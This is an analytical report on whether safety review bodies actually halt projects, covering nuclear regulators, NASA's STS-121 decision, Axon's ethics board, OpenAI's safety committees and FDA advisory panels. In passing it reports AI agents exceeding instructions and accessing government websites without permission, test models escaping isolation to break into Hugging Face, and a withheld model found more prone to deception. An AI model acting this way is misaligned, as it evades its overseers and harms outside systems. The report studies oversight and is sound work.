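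The commissioners can still refer a difficult case to the committee, as they did with the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire, where a slow chemical reaction has been damaging the concrete. Committee members visited the site, held a public meeting and concluded that the owner and the NRC's staff had the problem under control. Referral worked there because everyone already knew about the damage. Referral is less likely to catch a weakness that nobody has noticed, which an automatic review has some chance of finding.

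A bill would also end the mandatory reviews of new reactors. The committee would review an application only when the NRC decided that it should, according to *Support the Nuclear Advisory Committee Reform Act*, a summary from the office of the bill's sponsor, Rep. Harshbarger. It could still recommend issues for further review. The House passed the bill in early November (House Energy and Commerce Committee, *Chairman Guthrie Applauds House Passage of Six Bills*), but it also needs the Senate's approval. In July, as the House prepared to vote, Democrats warned that one of the nuclear bills could sideline independent safety experts (Portuondo 2026, *House Republicans tee up vote on nuclear bills*).

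The reformers of 1979 also wanted to end compulsory reviews, as supporters can fairly point out, but the presidential commission on Three Mile Island wanted the committee itself to choose which applications to examine and to be able to demand a formal answer from the NRC. According to the sponsor's summary, the regulator would choose instead. Publication would then protect the public much less, because the committee can't publish an objection to an application it never reviewed.

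### NASA after Columbia

On 16 January 2003 a piece of insulating foam broke off the space shuttle Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing. Engineers wanted pictures of the wing in orbit, but managers didn't obtain them. The shuttle broke up on its return on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts. Foam had broken off the same part of the tank on at least six earlier flights, and managers had come to see it mainly as a maintenance problem.

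In August 2003, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported that the managers responsible for the shuttle's cost and schedule also controlled decisions to relax its technical requirements. The board recommended an independent engineering authority, funded directly by NASA headquarters, with sole power to grant or veto exceptions to those requirements.

NASA adopted a softer version. It gave "technical authority" to its chief engineer and its chief of safety, who had their own lines of command down into the projects. An engineer who disagreed with a project manager could appeal up that line, as far as NASA's administrator. The administrator could overrule everyone, but only after hearing the objection. In the Columbia case, the engineers' request had been stopped several levels below the top.

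### The decision to fly STS-121

The first shuttle flight after Columbia, in July 2005, also lost a large piece of foam, which missed the spacecraft. NASA stopped flying and removed the two long foam ramps that had shed it. That left the ice/frost ramps, about three dozen smaller wedges of foam over the brackets that held pipes and cables to the tank. These wedges kept ice from forming on the brackets, but they had also shed foam. NASA was redesigning them, but the new design would not be ready for the next flight, STS-121.

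Managers met on 16 and 17 June 2006 to decide whether the shuttle Discovery was ready to fly. Chief engineer Christopher Scolese and safety chief Bryan O'Connor, a former astronaut, both recorded "no-go" on the readiness certificate because they wanted the ice/frost ramps fixed first. NASA's analysts had put the danger from the ramps in the worst category for severity and rated it as likely to occur at some point in the programme. NASA had only three shuttles left and needed them to finish the International Space Station.

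Michael Griffin, the administrator, decided to launch. He thought the rating overstated the danger, since the ramps had flown on every earlier mission without causing a disaster. The shuttles were due to retire in 2010, and a delay would crowd the remaining flights together, bringing back the schedule pressure that had contributed to the loss of Columbia. Shuttle managers also preferred to change one thing at a time. Removing the two long ramps had altered the airflow around the tank, and they wanted to see how the tank flew before changing more foam.

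Griffin also argued that if the heat shield was seriously damaged, Discovery's crew could wait on the space station until Atlantis came for them. Astronauts would inspect the shield in orbit with cameras and lasers on a long boom, and the station's crew would photograph it as Discovery approached. Griffin accepted that NASA would lose Discovery if the crew needed rescuing, and said he would move to end the shuttle programme if it lost another vehicle.

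Scolese and O'Connor announced that they would not appeal, because they objected to the risk to the shuttle and the programme, and accepted the risk to the crew, who could take refuge in the station. Suppose, for illustration, that foam had a 1 in 100 chance of ruining the heat shield, and that the rescue plan would work nine times in ten. The risk of losing Discovery would be 1 in 100, and the risk of losing the crew to foam would be 1 in 1,000. Someone could reasonably object strongly to the first risk and accept the second.

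The refuge was less reliable than that arithmetic suggests. Nine people would have had to live for weeks on a station that usually housed two or three, with life support equipment that had a history of breaking down. The rescue shuttle would have launched with the same kind of ramps. The plan also depended on the inspection finding the damage. An appeal would have gone to Griffin, who had already heard the argument, so the objectors may also have decided not to appeal because it could achieve little.

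Discovery launched on 4 July and landed safely on 17 July. Cameras showed that the tank had shed only small pieces of foam, mostly at heights where the air is too thin for them to do any harm.

### What a safe landing can show

The landing is very weak evidence about who was right. Suppose the objectors believed that the ramps had a 1 in 20 chance of destroying the shuttle, and Griffin believed it was 1 in 200. These invented estimates differ tenfold, yet a safe flight was 95% likely if the objectors were right and 99.5% likely if Griffin was. Someone who started out undecided between the two estimates should be only 51% confident in Griffin's after the landing. It would take about 50 safe flights in a row to favour his estimate by ten to one, and only 20 more shuttle missions flew before the fleet retired.

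A disaster would have been much stronger evidence, shifting the odds ten to one in favour of the objectors. But it would not have proved the decision wrong, since an accident with a 1 in 200 chance can still happen. Before Columbia, managers made the opposite mistake of finding foam loss more acceptable each time a shuttle returned safely after it.

The alternative to Griffin's decision was to wait for new ramps, which would have removed a known hazard but made the schedule more hurried and introduced an untested design. The camera footage from STS-121 is more useful for judging that choice than the shuttle's safe landing, because it showed how much foam came off and when. NASA later redesigned the ramps, which suggests that the managers who had voted to fly also thought the objection had merit.

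Scolese and O'Connor's objections were public before the launch, so anyone counting overrides would have found this one whether or not Discovery returned safely. The AEC's decision to overrule its advisers and grant Fermi 1 a permit became known because Murray spoke about it at a hearing.

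## AI developers' safety committees

No American law requires an AI company to have a safety committee or to obey one, but several developers have set up review bodies. The developers generally write the rules, choose the members and supply the information, and they can change the rules later. That makes it hard to tell from a committee's written rules whether it has a veto or only gives advice, so the best evidence is usually what happened when it objected.

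### Axon's armed drones

Axon, which makes Taser stun guns and police body cameras, set up a board of outside experts in 2018 to advise it on the ethics of its technology. The board could not block a product. In 2019 it recommended keeping facial recognition off body cameras, and Axon agreed.

In 2022 Axon consulted its AI ethics board about a small trial in which police would fly drones carrying Tasers. The members voted eight to four against it. A few weeks later a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced that the company would develop Taser drones to stop school shootings. The plan was much bigger than the one the board had rejected, and members published their objections the same day. Smith paused the project three days later, and nine members resigned.

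Axon's pause counts as a suspension, a type of halt, because the board had objected on the record and the company stopped within days. Many other people also opposed the plan, so the board was not solely responsible. Its members had used their only two powers, publicity and resignation, and they could resign only once. In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras with facial recognition, a feature the board had persuaded the company not to adopt six years earlier.

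### OpenAI's two review bodies

OpenAI has published more about its safety arrangements than most developers, and a court case has revealed further details. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls the for-profit company that builds and sells the models. Within the company, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group reviews dangerous capabilities. The Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the nonprofit's board, oversees the company.

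OpenAI's advisory group works under the *Preparedness Framework*, the company's rules for its most capable models. The framework sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for abilities such as hacking. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model that reaches High until it has reduced the risks enough, and the framework requires safeguards for a model that reaches Critical even during development. The group's members work for OpenAI's leadership, which can approve or reject the safeguards they recommend, so the group has only advisory power.

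The board committee also began as an advisory body. OpenAI created it in May 2024 to make recommendations to the full board, and its first members included Sam Altman, the chief executive whose projects it would review (OpenAI, 2024). In September OpenAI announced a new line-up without Altman, chaired by Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, formerly Sony's top lawyer.

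The new committee and the full board could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. In an update for the February 2025 AI summit in Paris, OpenAI (2025) described this power as the committee's own.

### The California memorandum

The committee's powers became firmer when OpenAI reorganised its for-profit arm. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, could have objected, and they asked for concessions. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), signed with OpenAI that October, covers safety in paragraphs 8 to 11.

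Paragraph 8 requires the company's directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide on safety and security. The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people at most work, benefits all of humanity. A drug company's managers have no such restriction when they consider a monitoring committee's advice.

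Paragraph 9 keeps the committee in the nonprofit and requires the company to sign a contract giving it "an effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions. Paragraph 10 keeps the committee's chair off the company's board but lets the chair attend all board meetings and see any safety information the board receives.

Under paragraph 11, the committee can require safety measures, up to halting a model's release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. OpenAI must give the attorney general advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority.

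OpenAI had to send the approval contract to the attorney general but has not published it. Outsiders can't tell which decisions need approval, or whether the company must wait if the committee doesn't respond. It is also unclear whether the committee can stop training as well as releases. Its remit includes the safety of "model development", which suggests it can stop training, but paragraph 11 explicitly gives it the power to stop only releases. OpenAI has also not published the September 2024 board resolution that details the committee's authority.

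The five questions about a review body's power give quite different answers for the two bodies.

| Question | Safety Advisory Group | Safety and Security Committee |
|---|---|---|
| What happens if it says nothing? | Leadership decides | The release probably waits, but the contract is secret |
| Who may override it? | OpenAI's leadership | Nobody in the company, if the contract matches the memorandum |
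| Must anyone explain an override? | No published duty | No published duty |
| What is the penalty for ignoring it? | Little, unless the company also breaks a framework that California law makes it follow | Breach of contract, and possibly a court case brought by the attorney general |
| Who appoints and supports it? | The company | The nonprofit's board, using resources the company must supply |

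The committee has a veto on paper, but its weak point is that most of the nonprofit's board members also sit on the company's board.

### Two requested delays

Kolter gave the only detailed public account of how the committee has used its powers when he testified in Musk v. Altman on 12 May 2026. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, had sued it for abandoning its charitable purpose. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that campaigns for nonprofit control of OpenAI, quotes the transcript. Kolter said that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models", and that many other times it had asked for more information before its final review, which also caused delays. He said the company had not pushed back.

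These delays probably count as halts, because the committee's chair testified that its requests had caused them. But he did not say which models it had delayed, for how long or why, so nobody can check whether the company had meant to release them earlier. The testimony also helped OpenAI, which was defending itself against a claim that its nonprofit no longer mattered.

Kolter's mention of a final review suggests that OpenAI does in practice wait for the committee before releasing its models. The committee seems to work much like an ethics board, mostly by asking questions. A data request is an easy way to stop a release because nobody has to accuse the company of wanting to ship something dangerous. But the request doesn't delay the release if the company would have needed a few more days anyway.

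The lack of pushback could mean that OpenAI respects the committee, or that the committee has only requested delays the company could easily accept. Neither OpenAI nor the committee has disclosed a case in which the committee ordered a halt to a release against the company's wishes.

### Who slowed Astra

OpenAI held back its own work several times between August and late September 2026, but none of the public accounts supports attributing these decisions to the committee.

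The first decision concerned Astra, a model OpenAI was preparing to release. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could no longer rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for hacking. It had reached this conclusion the night before, from its own tests and expert assessments. A model reaches the threshold if it can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules.

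| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | Who publicly took responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Paused some work with Astra | The company |
| 18 August | Disclosed a two-week pause in some training and a hold on its largest planned run | The company |
| 28 August | Restarted its largest run | The company |
| Week before 28 September | Paused training of its most advanced models | The company |
| 28 September | Held back GPT-6.1 Astra | Saachi Jain, head of safety systems |

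The August decisions followed from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which required the company to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Under that framework, the Safety Advisory Group normally makes a recommendation and leadership decides. The August decisions most likely came about this way, but OpenAI did not describe the steps. The board committee may have pressed for a pause, approved one or simply heard about it.

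OpenAI defined the threshold before it had a model that might cross it, much as a drug trial sets its stopping boundary in advance. But according to Not For Private Gain, the framework did not list safeguards for Critical models. OpenAI had planned to add them before any model reached that level, but Astra reached it first, so OpenAI had to work out under pressure what would justify starting again.

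OpenAI described the burden of the pause in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. Many Astra projects were still waiting to move to more secure systems. New monitoring software used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored.

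One of OpenAI's new rules reverses the usual default of letting work continue when a risk is uncertain. When monitoring software flags a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A shift worker who is unsure should stop the work without having to persuade a manager first. This seems a better design than most committees have, but it depends on the software detecting the problem and on staff following a rule that slows their colleagues down.

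The slowdown widened in September. On 23 September, Altman told the UN Security Council that no level of catastrophic risk from AI was acceptable and called for global standards, according to *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (Stanciuc, 2026). Around the same time, OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that its AI agents had exceeded their instructions and, among other things, accessed government websites without permission.

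On 28 September OpenAI held back a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) attributes the decision to concerns raised by OpenAI's researchers. Jain said the model was more persistent in finishing tasks and "didn't quite meet the bar", because the company had to balance persistence against unauthorised behaviour. Jackson's *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (2026) reports that the model scored poorly on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, and was more prone to deception than earlier models.

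The Associated Press called OpenAI's decision a delay, while Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reported that the company would not release the model. Either way, the decision counts as a halt, since OpenAI had planned an October release and cancelled it, citing safety. OpenAI's own staff found the problem, and the company made the decision, which Jackson called "seemingly unilateral".

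Some scepticism about OpenAI's motives is reasonable. OpenAI announced the decision a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, when the industry was under pressure over rogue agents and looking cautious had obvious value. But holding back a finished model loses a company sales and gives its competitors time. Releasing a model that deceives its users would also have been bad for business, so the decision doesn't show what OpenAI would do with a model that was dangerous but commercially attractive.

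### A part-time committee

Not For Private Gain's main complaint is that the committee may lack the means to use its powers. All its members are part-time directors, and the coalition found no public evidence that anyone works for the committee full-time. The nonprofit had hired people to run its grants but had no chief executive. At the trial, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization" and the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety".

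OpenAI's committee is part-time, like drug-trial monitoring committees, but those usually have a statistician to prepare their reports. Under the arrangement announced in 2024, the company's leadership briefs OpenAI's committee on major releases. If the company misses a problem or understates it, the committee will probably miss it too. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the committee has formal authority over releases, but whoever writes the briefing has much of the real authority.

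The memorandum requires the company to give the nonprofit, free of charge, whatever staff and resources it reasonably needs. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides, so the committee could have its own analysts if the board insisted. But according to the campaign site *OpenAI Report Card*, nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, so they would be requesting resources from a company they also govern.

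The overlap also matters for the committee's own votes. If the three ordinary members OpenAI named in 2024 still serve, all of them sit on both boards. The campaign site also lists D'Angelo among the insiders who own shares in Cerebras, a chip company that signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the memorandum. OpenAI has not published the details of its conflict-of-interest policy, so outsiders can't tell whether he would have to sit out a review, as a member of an ethics board would. The shareholding is not evidence that he has reviewed a model leniently.

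OpenAI has answered the charge of divided loyalty mostly with legal requirements. Directors who sit on both boards must take yearly training on their duties, and both boards must put the mission first on safety questions. These requirements may be enough when a director sees a clear danger, but they help less in doubtful cases, where a director who also has to think about revenue may sincerely find the optimistic reading more convincing.

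In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software. The hardest question for the committee is what it knew before then. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about earlier failures of the same kind of isolation. OpenAI has said that the committee will oversee its investigation, which is a proper role for it but doesn't show what it knew earlier.

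A veto over releases would not have helped anyway, because OpenAI had not released the models involved. Review at AI companies has traditionally focused on launches, much as regulators at Edenville focused on the spillway. If the committee's secret contract also covers training and internal testing, the committee could have acted, but only if someone had told it what was happening. Outsiders don't know whether the contract covers these stages, which is probably the best reason to publish it.

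The coalition also thinks OpenAI is weakening its rules. In May 2026 the company published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with California's law on advanced AI and the EU's code of practice. OpenAI can face penalties in California for violating the framework. In it, the company promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risks are unacceptable, but mentions the Safety Advisory Group mainly as a source of recommendations that inform that judgement. According to the coalition, the new framework omits the older one's commitment to stop further development of a Critical model and applies mostly to models already deployed outside the company.

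OpenAI presents the two documents as a pair. The newer one explains how OpenAI meets its legal obligations, and OpenAI promises to keep using the older one, including where its practices go further than the law. The August pause supports this account, since OpenAI followed a commitment that appears only in the older document. Because the commitment is not in the newer document, OpenAI could drop it without facing a fine. Penalties for breaking published rules also give companies a reason to publish less demanding ones.

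### Paul Christiano and the dismissed researchers

On 9 September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the committee. Christiano led AI alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that also studies alignment. He also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he will recuse himself from anything involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations. Because he is only a non-voting observer on the company's board, his appointment met the memorandum's requirement for a second director who serves the nonprofit alone, about six weeks before the deadline.

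In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026), a member of the company's safety committee, put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three years. He described these figures as rough personal beliefs that don't come from a model. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and he wrote that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's practices.

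His arrival probably makes the committee better at asking questions. Inspectors at Toddbrook missed the dangerous spillway for decades until someone showed one of them the drawings, and an expert knows which technical documents to ask for. But he has one vote on the committee, and the vetoes that matter most to him would be over training. He urged people to judge OpenAI, and all developers, by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify.

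The committee also depends on staff being willing to share information with it. In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni. In an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they asked the committee and the Safety Advisory Group to look into the effects of the dismissals. They denied being the source of a leak to the press and wrote that their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns and to work with outside experts. Two of them had helped with the Hugging Face investigation.

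This is one side of an employment dispute, and a company is entitled to protect its secrets. But if the letter is right about the mood inside OpenAI, the committee could be seriously affected, because part-time directors can't read test results for every model. They rely on insiders who notice problems and feel safe reporting them.

In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside research groups, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would assess its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The protocols cover conflicts of interest, disputes and publication of the findings. The assessors are advisers, because OpenAI makes the decisions. They have more time on site than the committee, and OpenAI can't dismiss them from their main jobs as it can its staff, though it could decline to invite them back.

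### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta

Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for its Responsible Scaling Policy make the decisions under that policy. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, can elect most of the company's directors, and its trustees own no shares in Anthropic. The trustees could therefore replace a board that neglected safety. This power is strong but very slow, and the policy gives them no vote on individual releases.

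Anthropic once promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. It dropped the unconditional version of that promise in February 2026, partly on the grounds that pausing alone would leave less careful developers in the lead. Two months later, it restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because the model was so good at finding security flaws. Anthropic presented the restriction as its own decision and did not credit a review body.

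When OpenAI announced its training pause in August, Anthropic replied that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic's models had also been involved in security incidents that summer. Nobody outside a company could check its claim that it has no need to pause, though the claim may well be right.

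Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework requires a written argument that the risks are acceptable before Google deploys a model with certain dangerous abilities. Internal councils of Google and DeepMind staff review the argument. Meta's Frontier AI Framework, as published in February 2025, committed the company to stop developing a model if it could not reduce a critical risk the model posed, and to keep a high-risk model in-house until it had reduced the risk. Meta's senior managers make the final judgement.

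| Developer | Who decides on a release | Who outside management has power |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Company leadership | Nonprofit committee, which can halt a release |
| Anthropic | Chief executive and the responsible officer | A trust that can elect most directors |
| Google DeepMind | Internal councils and management | The parent company's board, as at any company |
| Meta | Senior managers | The company's board, as at any company |

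Meta has shown that a company can bind itself to outsiders' decisions. Its Oversight Board, a panel of lawyers, journalists and others, can order it to restore or remove individual posts, and Meta has promised to obey unless doing so would break the law. Meta has given the board no such power over AI models. An order to delay a model could cost Meta far more than an order about one post, which costs it almost nothing.

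### Microsoft and OpenAI's joint board

OpenAI used to share a Deployment Safety Board with Microsoft, its largest backer. The board had members from both companies and was supposed to review powerful models before either company deployed them. Witnesses at the Musk v. Altman trial described two occasions when someone bypassed the board or might have done so.

Rosie Campbell, who had worked on OpenAI's safety policies, testified that Microsoft had put a version of GPT-4 into its Bing search engine in India before the board had reviewed it. Campbell did not think that model was very dangerous, but wanted the companies to get used to following the process before the risks grew. When a former OpenAI employee told the story in 2024, Microsoft first denied it and then confirmed it.

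Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had told her the legal department had decided a new model did not need to go to the board. She checked with the company's top lawyer, who gave a different account, and made sure the board reviewed the model anyway. Altman defended his honesty when he testified at the same trial.

The Indian launch bypassed the board rather than overriding it, because the board had not yet objected. The *Brucella* experiments at the University of Wisconsin also bypassed review. Murati's case ended better because she checked what she had been told and cared about the answer. A review body that relies on a senior manager to do that is weak by default, whatever its formal powers.

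### Can a government hold back a release?

No US federal agency appears to have the power to license AI models or require approval before a release, as the FDA does for drugs. When OpenAI delayed Astra, a White House official told Axios that the company had "voluntarily informed" the administration. *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the White House announced its own framework that August for evaluating advanced models but decided not to make it public. It is hard to hold a company to criteria that the public can't read, although officials may use them privately to pressure it.

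Other federal powers work indirectly. On 14 October, the Federal Trade Commission demanded documents about safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic. The commission enforces consumer protection law and can sue companies over unfair or deceptive practices, but it usually acts after the harm has occurred. Members of Congress have proposed an AI Kill Switch Act, which is discussed in a news report posted by Rep. Ted Lieu's office.

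The memorandum gives California more leverage over OpenAI than the federal government has. If the company ignored the committee's order to halt a release, the attorney general could argue in a San Francisco court that OpenAI had broken its agreement. The memorandum does not let the attorney general halt a release on safety grounds if the committee has approved it. California's law on advanced AI requires OpenAI and other large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it or face fines, but it doesn't require them to get approval for a model.

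Jackson thinks the decision about GPT-6.1 Astra was probably right but worries that a private company made it. The next company to face such a choice might be short of money or more confident in its tests. A regulator would need to understand the model at least as well as its developer does, but it could delay a release while it learned, which an adviser can't do.

Since August 2023, China has required companies to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. Regulators have concentrated on political content, and the system seems less suited to catching a model that uses hacking to escape a test environment.

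The European Commission has had enforcement powers over general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, and ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall one, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover for refusing. The Commission does not approve models in advance, so a release goes ahead by default and officials have to build a case against it. A recall would work for a model on the developer's own computers, because the developer can switch it off, but would do little about a model that people have already downloaded.

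## What the cases show about which designs stop projects

The table compares the review bodies described so far, except those too new to have a record. It includes regulators only where they judged a project's safety themselves.

| Body | Power | If it says nothing | Who has the raw evidence | Who appoints and pays | Objections public? | Recorded halt | Override or miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
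| Ethics boards (IRBs) | Veto | Study waits | Researchers | University, or clients' fees | No | Delays: 13 of 168 studies at one hospital | Coast's approval of a fake device; Hopkins asthma study |
| Data monitoring committees | Advice | Trial continues | The committee | Usually the sponsor | Rarely | Terminations: CAST, torcetrapib | Let moricizine continue in CAST |
| Outside reviewers at Auburn | Advice | Work continues | Owner's consultants and the reviewers | Federal and state governments | Yes | Delay of about five years | Interior Secretary rejected the largest estimate |
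| Vale's expert panel | Advice | Dam stays in place | Vale and its consultants | Vale | No | None known | Auditors used 1.05, not the panel's 1.3 |
| Brazil's dam auditors | Near-veto | Agency can shut the dam | Auditor, relying on the owner's data | Dam owner | No; the agency gets a certificate | Suspensions: over 50 dams in 2019 | Certified the Brumadinho dam |
| English inspecting engineers | Binding orders | Reservoir stays full | Engineer and owner | Owner, from a government list | Orders go to the regulator | None at Toddbrook | Toddbrook's deadline fell after the collapse |
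| Edenville's regulators (FERC, then Michigan) | Binding orders | Lake stays full | Owner's consultants | Government | FERC's orders | Termination of power generation, 2018 | Missed the weak embankment |
| University biosafety committees | Veto | Most work waits | Researchers | University | Minutes since June 2025 | No national count | Never saw Wisconsin's *Brucella* experiments |
| NIH gene therapy panel | Near-veto until 1997, then mostly advice | Trial waited until 1997 | Researchers | NIH | Yes | None documented | FDA reversed its condition on the Gelsinger trial |
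| Biosecurity board | Advice | Journals may publish | Researchers | US government | Yes | Delay: bird flu papers | None; it changed its own advice |
| Reactor safeguards committee | Advice | Licence waits for its report (since 1957) | Applicant and regulator | Regulator | Since 1957 | None established | Fermi 1 permit, 1956 |
| NASA's chief engineer and safety chief | Objection on the record | Launch goes ahead | Shared with managers | NASA | Yes, in 2006 | None | STS-121 launch |
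| Axon's ethics board | Advice | Product goes ahead | Axon | Axon | Members published their own | Suspension: Taser drones | Drone plan announced after an 8–4 vote against a trial |
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Advice | Leadership decides | Company staff | OpenAI | No | None clearly its own | None known |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Veto over releases | Release probably waits | Company staff | Nonprofit's board | No | Two delays, by its chair's account | None known |
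| Microsoft and OpenAI's joint board | Review before launch | Unclear | Company staff | Both companies | No | None known | Bing launch in India bypassed it |
| FDA's drug advisory committees | Advice | FDA decides alone | Drug company and FDA | FDA | Yes | 40 of 60 opposed drugs stayed unapproved; cause unproven | FDA eventually approved the other 20 |

### The FDA's advisory committees

Only the last row has large counts. The FDA can ask a panel of outside doctors, scientists and patient or consumer representatives whether it should approve a drug. The panel questions the company and the FDA's staff in an open meeting and usually votes. These panels judge a trial's results after it ends, whereas a data monitoring committee watches the trial while it runs. The FDA may decide against a panel's advice.

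*Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) examined 409 advisory committee meetings from 2010 to 2021. Panels voted on a new drug at 219 of them, favouring the drug at 149, opposing it at 66 and tying at four. The study then checked what the FDA had done one year after each vote and by 30 November 2022. The November 2022 count leaves out eight votes that a second meeting replaced.

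| Panel's vote on a new drug | FDA in line after one year | FDA in line by November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| In favour | 127 of 149 (85%) | 142 of 147 (97%) |
| Against | 58 of 66 (88%) | 40 of 60 (67%) |

A year after a panel voted, the FDA was about as likely to have followed a negative vote as a positive one. The later figures are more lopsided because companies can come back with new evidence, so approvals keep increasing in both rows. Among approved drugs, the median wait was 74 days after a favourable vote and 700 days after an unfavourable one, so many of the 20 approvals after a negative vote were probably not overrides. A few clearly were. Panels wanted the FDA to wait for trial results on the cancer drugs selinexor and olaparib, but it approved both before the results arrived.

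The FDA rarely asked its advisers again before approving a drug they had opposed. It asked them again about six drugs, and each time the panel changed its vote to yes.

When the FDA agrees with its advisers, that doesn't prove they influenced it. Daval and colleagues point out that the advisers may persuade the FDA or may simply predict its decision. The FDA may also organise a meeting to favour the decision it wants. Its staff present their own analysis to the panel, so some agreement is to be expected. In July 2026 a panel considered deramiocel, Capricor's cell therapy for a form of muscular dystrophy. Meglio (2026) reports in *FDA Advisory Committee Votes Against Deramiocel for DMD Cardiomyopathy* that FDA reviewers argued the trial had succeeded only after Capricor changed how it would analyse the results, and that the panel voted nine to three against the therapy. The FDA refused it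 in November, but Wu (2026) reports in *FDA again turns back Capricor Duchenne cell therapy* that the agency blamed "serious data integrity violations", so the vote may not have caused the refusal.

The FDA has also consulted its panels less often, holding 50 meetings in 2012 and 18 in 2021. An earlier study cited by Daval and colleagues found that panels had reviewed more than half of the new drugs approved in 2010 but only 6% of those approved in 2021.

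The use of panels fell much further in 2025. *As controversial decisions mount, FDA shuns public advisory meetings* (Lawrence, 2026) counts 14 meetings across the agency that year, down from 38 in 2024. In September 2025 George Tidmarsh, then head of the FDA's drug centre, said of panels on individual drugs, "I don't think they're needed" (KFF Health News, *Under Trump, FDA Seeks To Abandon Expert Reviews of New Drugs*). Days later he denied saying that the FDA would abandon them.

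The FDA went against its advisers on three of seven drugs in 2025, compared with 16% of the time from 2020 to 2024, according to an analysis by the investment bank Jefferies reported in BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025*. It approved two of the three after a negative vote. Seven decisions are too few to establish a trend, because even if the FDA's underlying rate of disagreement were still 16%, it would go against its advisers on at least three of seven drugs about 9% of the time by chance.

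No FDA advisory panel considered an individual drug between July 2025 and 30 April 2026. The panels came back after the agency's leadership changed. In July 2026 one voted 10 to 3 for RP1, a melanoma treatment that the FDA had already refused twice, and the agency approved it a week later, according to FDA Law Blog's *The FDA AdComm Reboot*. The panel had only four standing members in the week of the vote, BioSpace's *FDA has recommitted to adcomms but to what end* reported, and in September the FDA began a national search for new members. The revival may not last, because it owed a lot to the acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, and on 1 December Gardner (2026), in *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner*, reported another change of leadership.

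### Does a veto halt more than advice?

Some of the clearest halts in the table followed non-binding advice. Pfizer ended the torcetrapib trial, and the heart institute stopped two of the three drugs in CAST, because committees with no legal power recommended it. Axon suspended its drone project after its ethics board objected. But people with binding powers approved the fake device in the Coast case and the Hopkins asthma study, and left the reservoirs at Toddbrook and Edenville full.

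Review bodies with veto power have mostly delayed projects. Chlebowski's ethics board deferred 13 studies, and Kolter testified that OpenAI's committee had twice requested a delay. Brazil's mining agency shut more than 50 dams in 2019, which no adviser could have done, although by then a disaster had frightened the auditors.

The claim that a veto stops more projects has better support from logic than from the cases. If two reviewers have the same evidence and raise the same objections, the one with a veto will halt at least as many projects as the other, which is why the veto came out ahead in the two-reviewer model. Some of a veto's effect also goes unrecorded, because proponents who expect a refusal fix or drop the project first. A veto probably does halt more projects, other things being equal, but these bodies differ so much in other ways that knowing who holds a veto is a poor way to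 predict who will stop a project.

The FDA's record suggests that advice can come close to a veto. A year after its panels' unfavourable votes, the agency had held to 88% of them, more than the 80% assumed for advice in the model. But the model's adviser was trying to persuade a proponent, whereas the FDA's panels advise a regulator that does not sell the drugs it reviews.

### Who has the evidence

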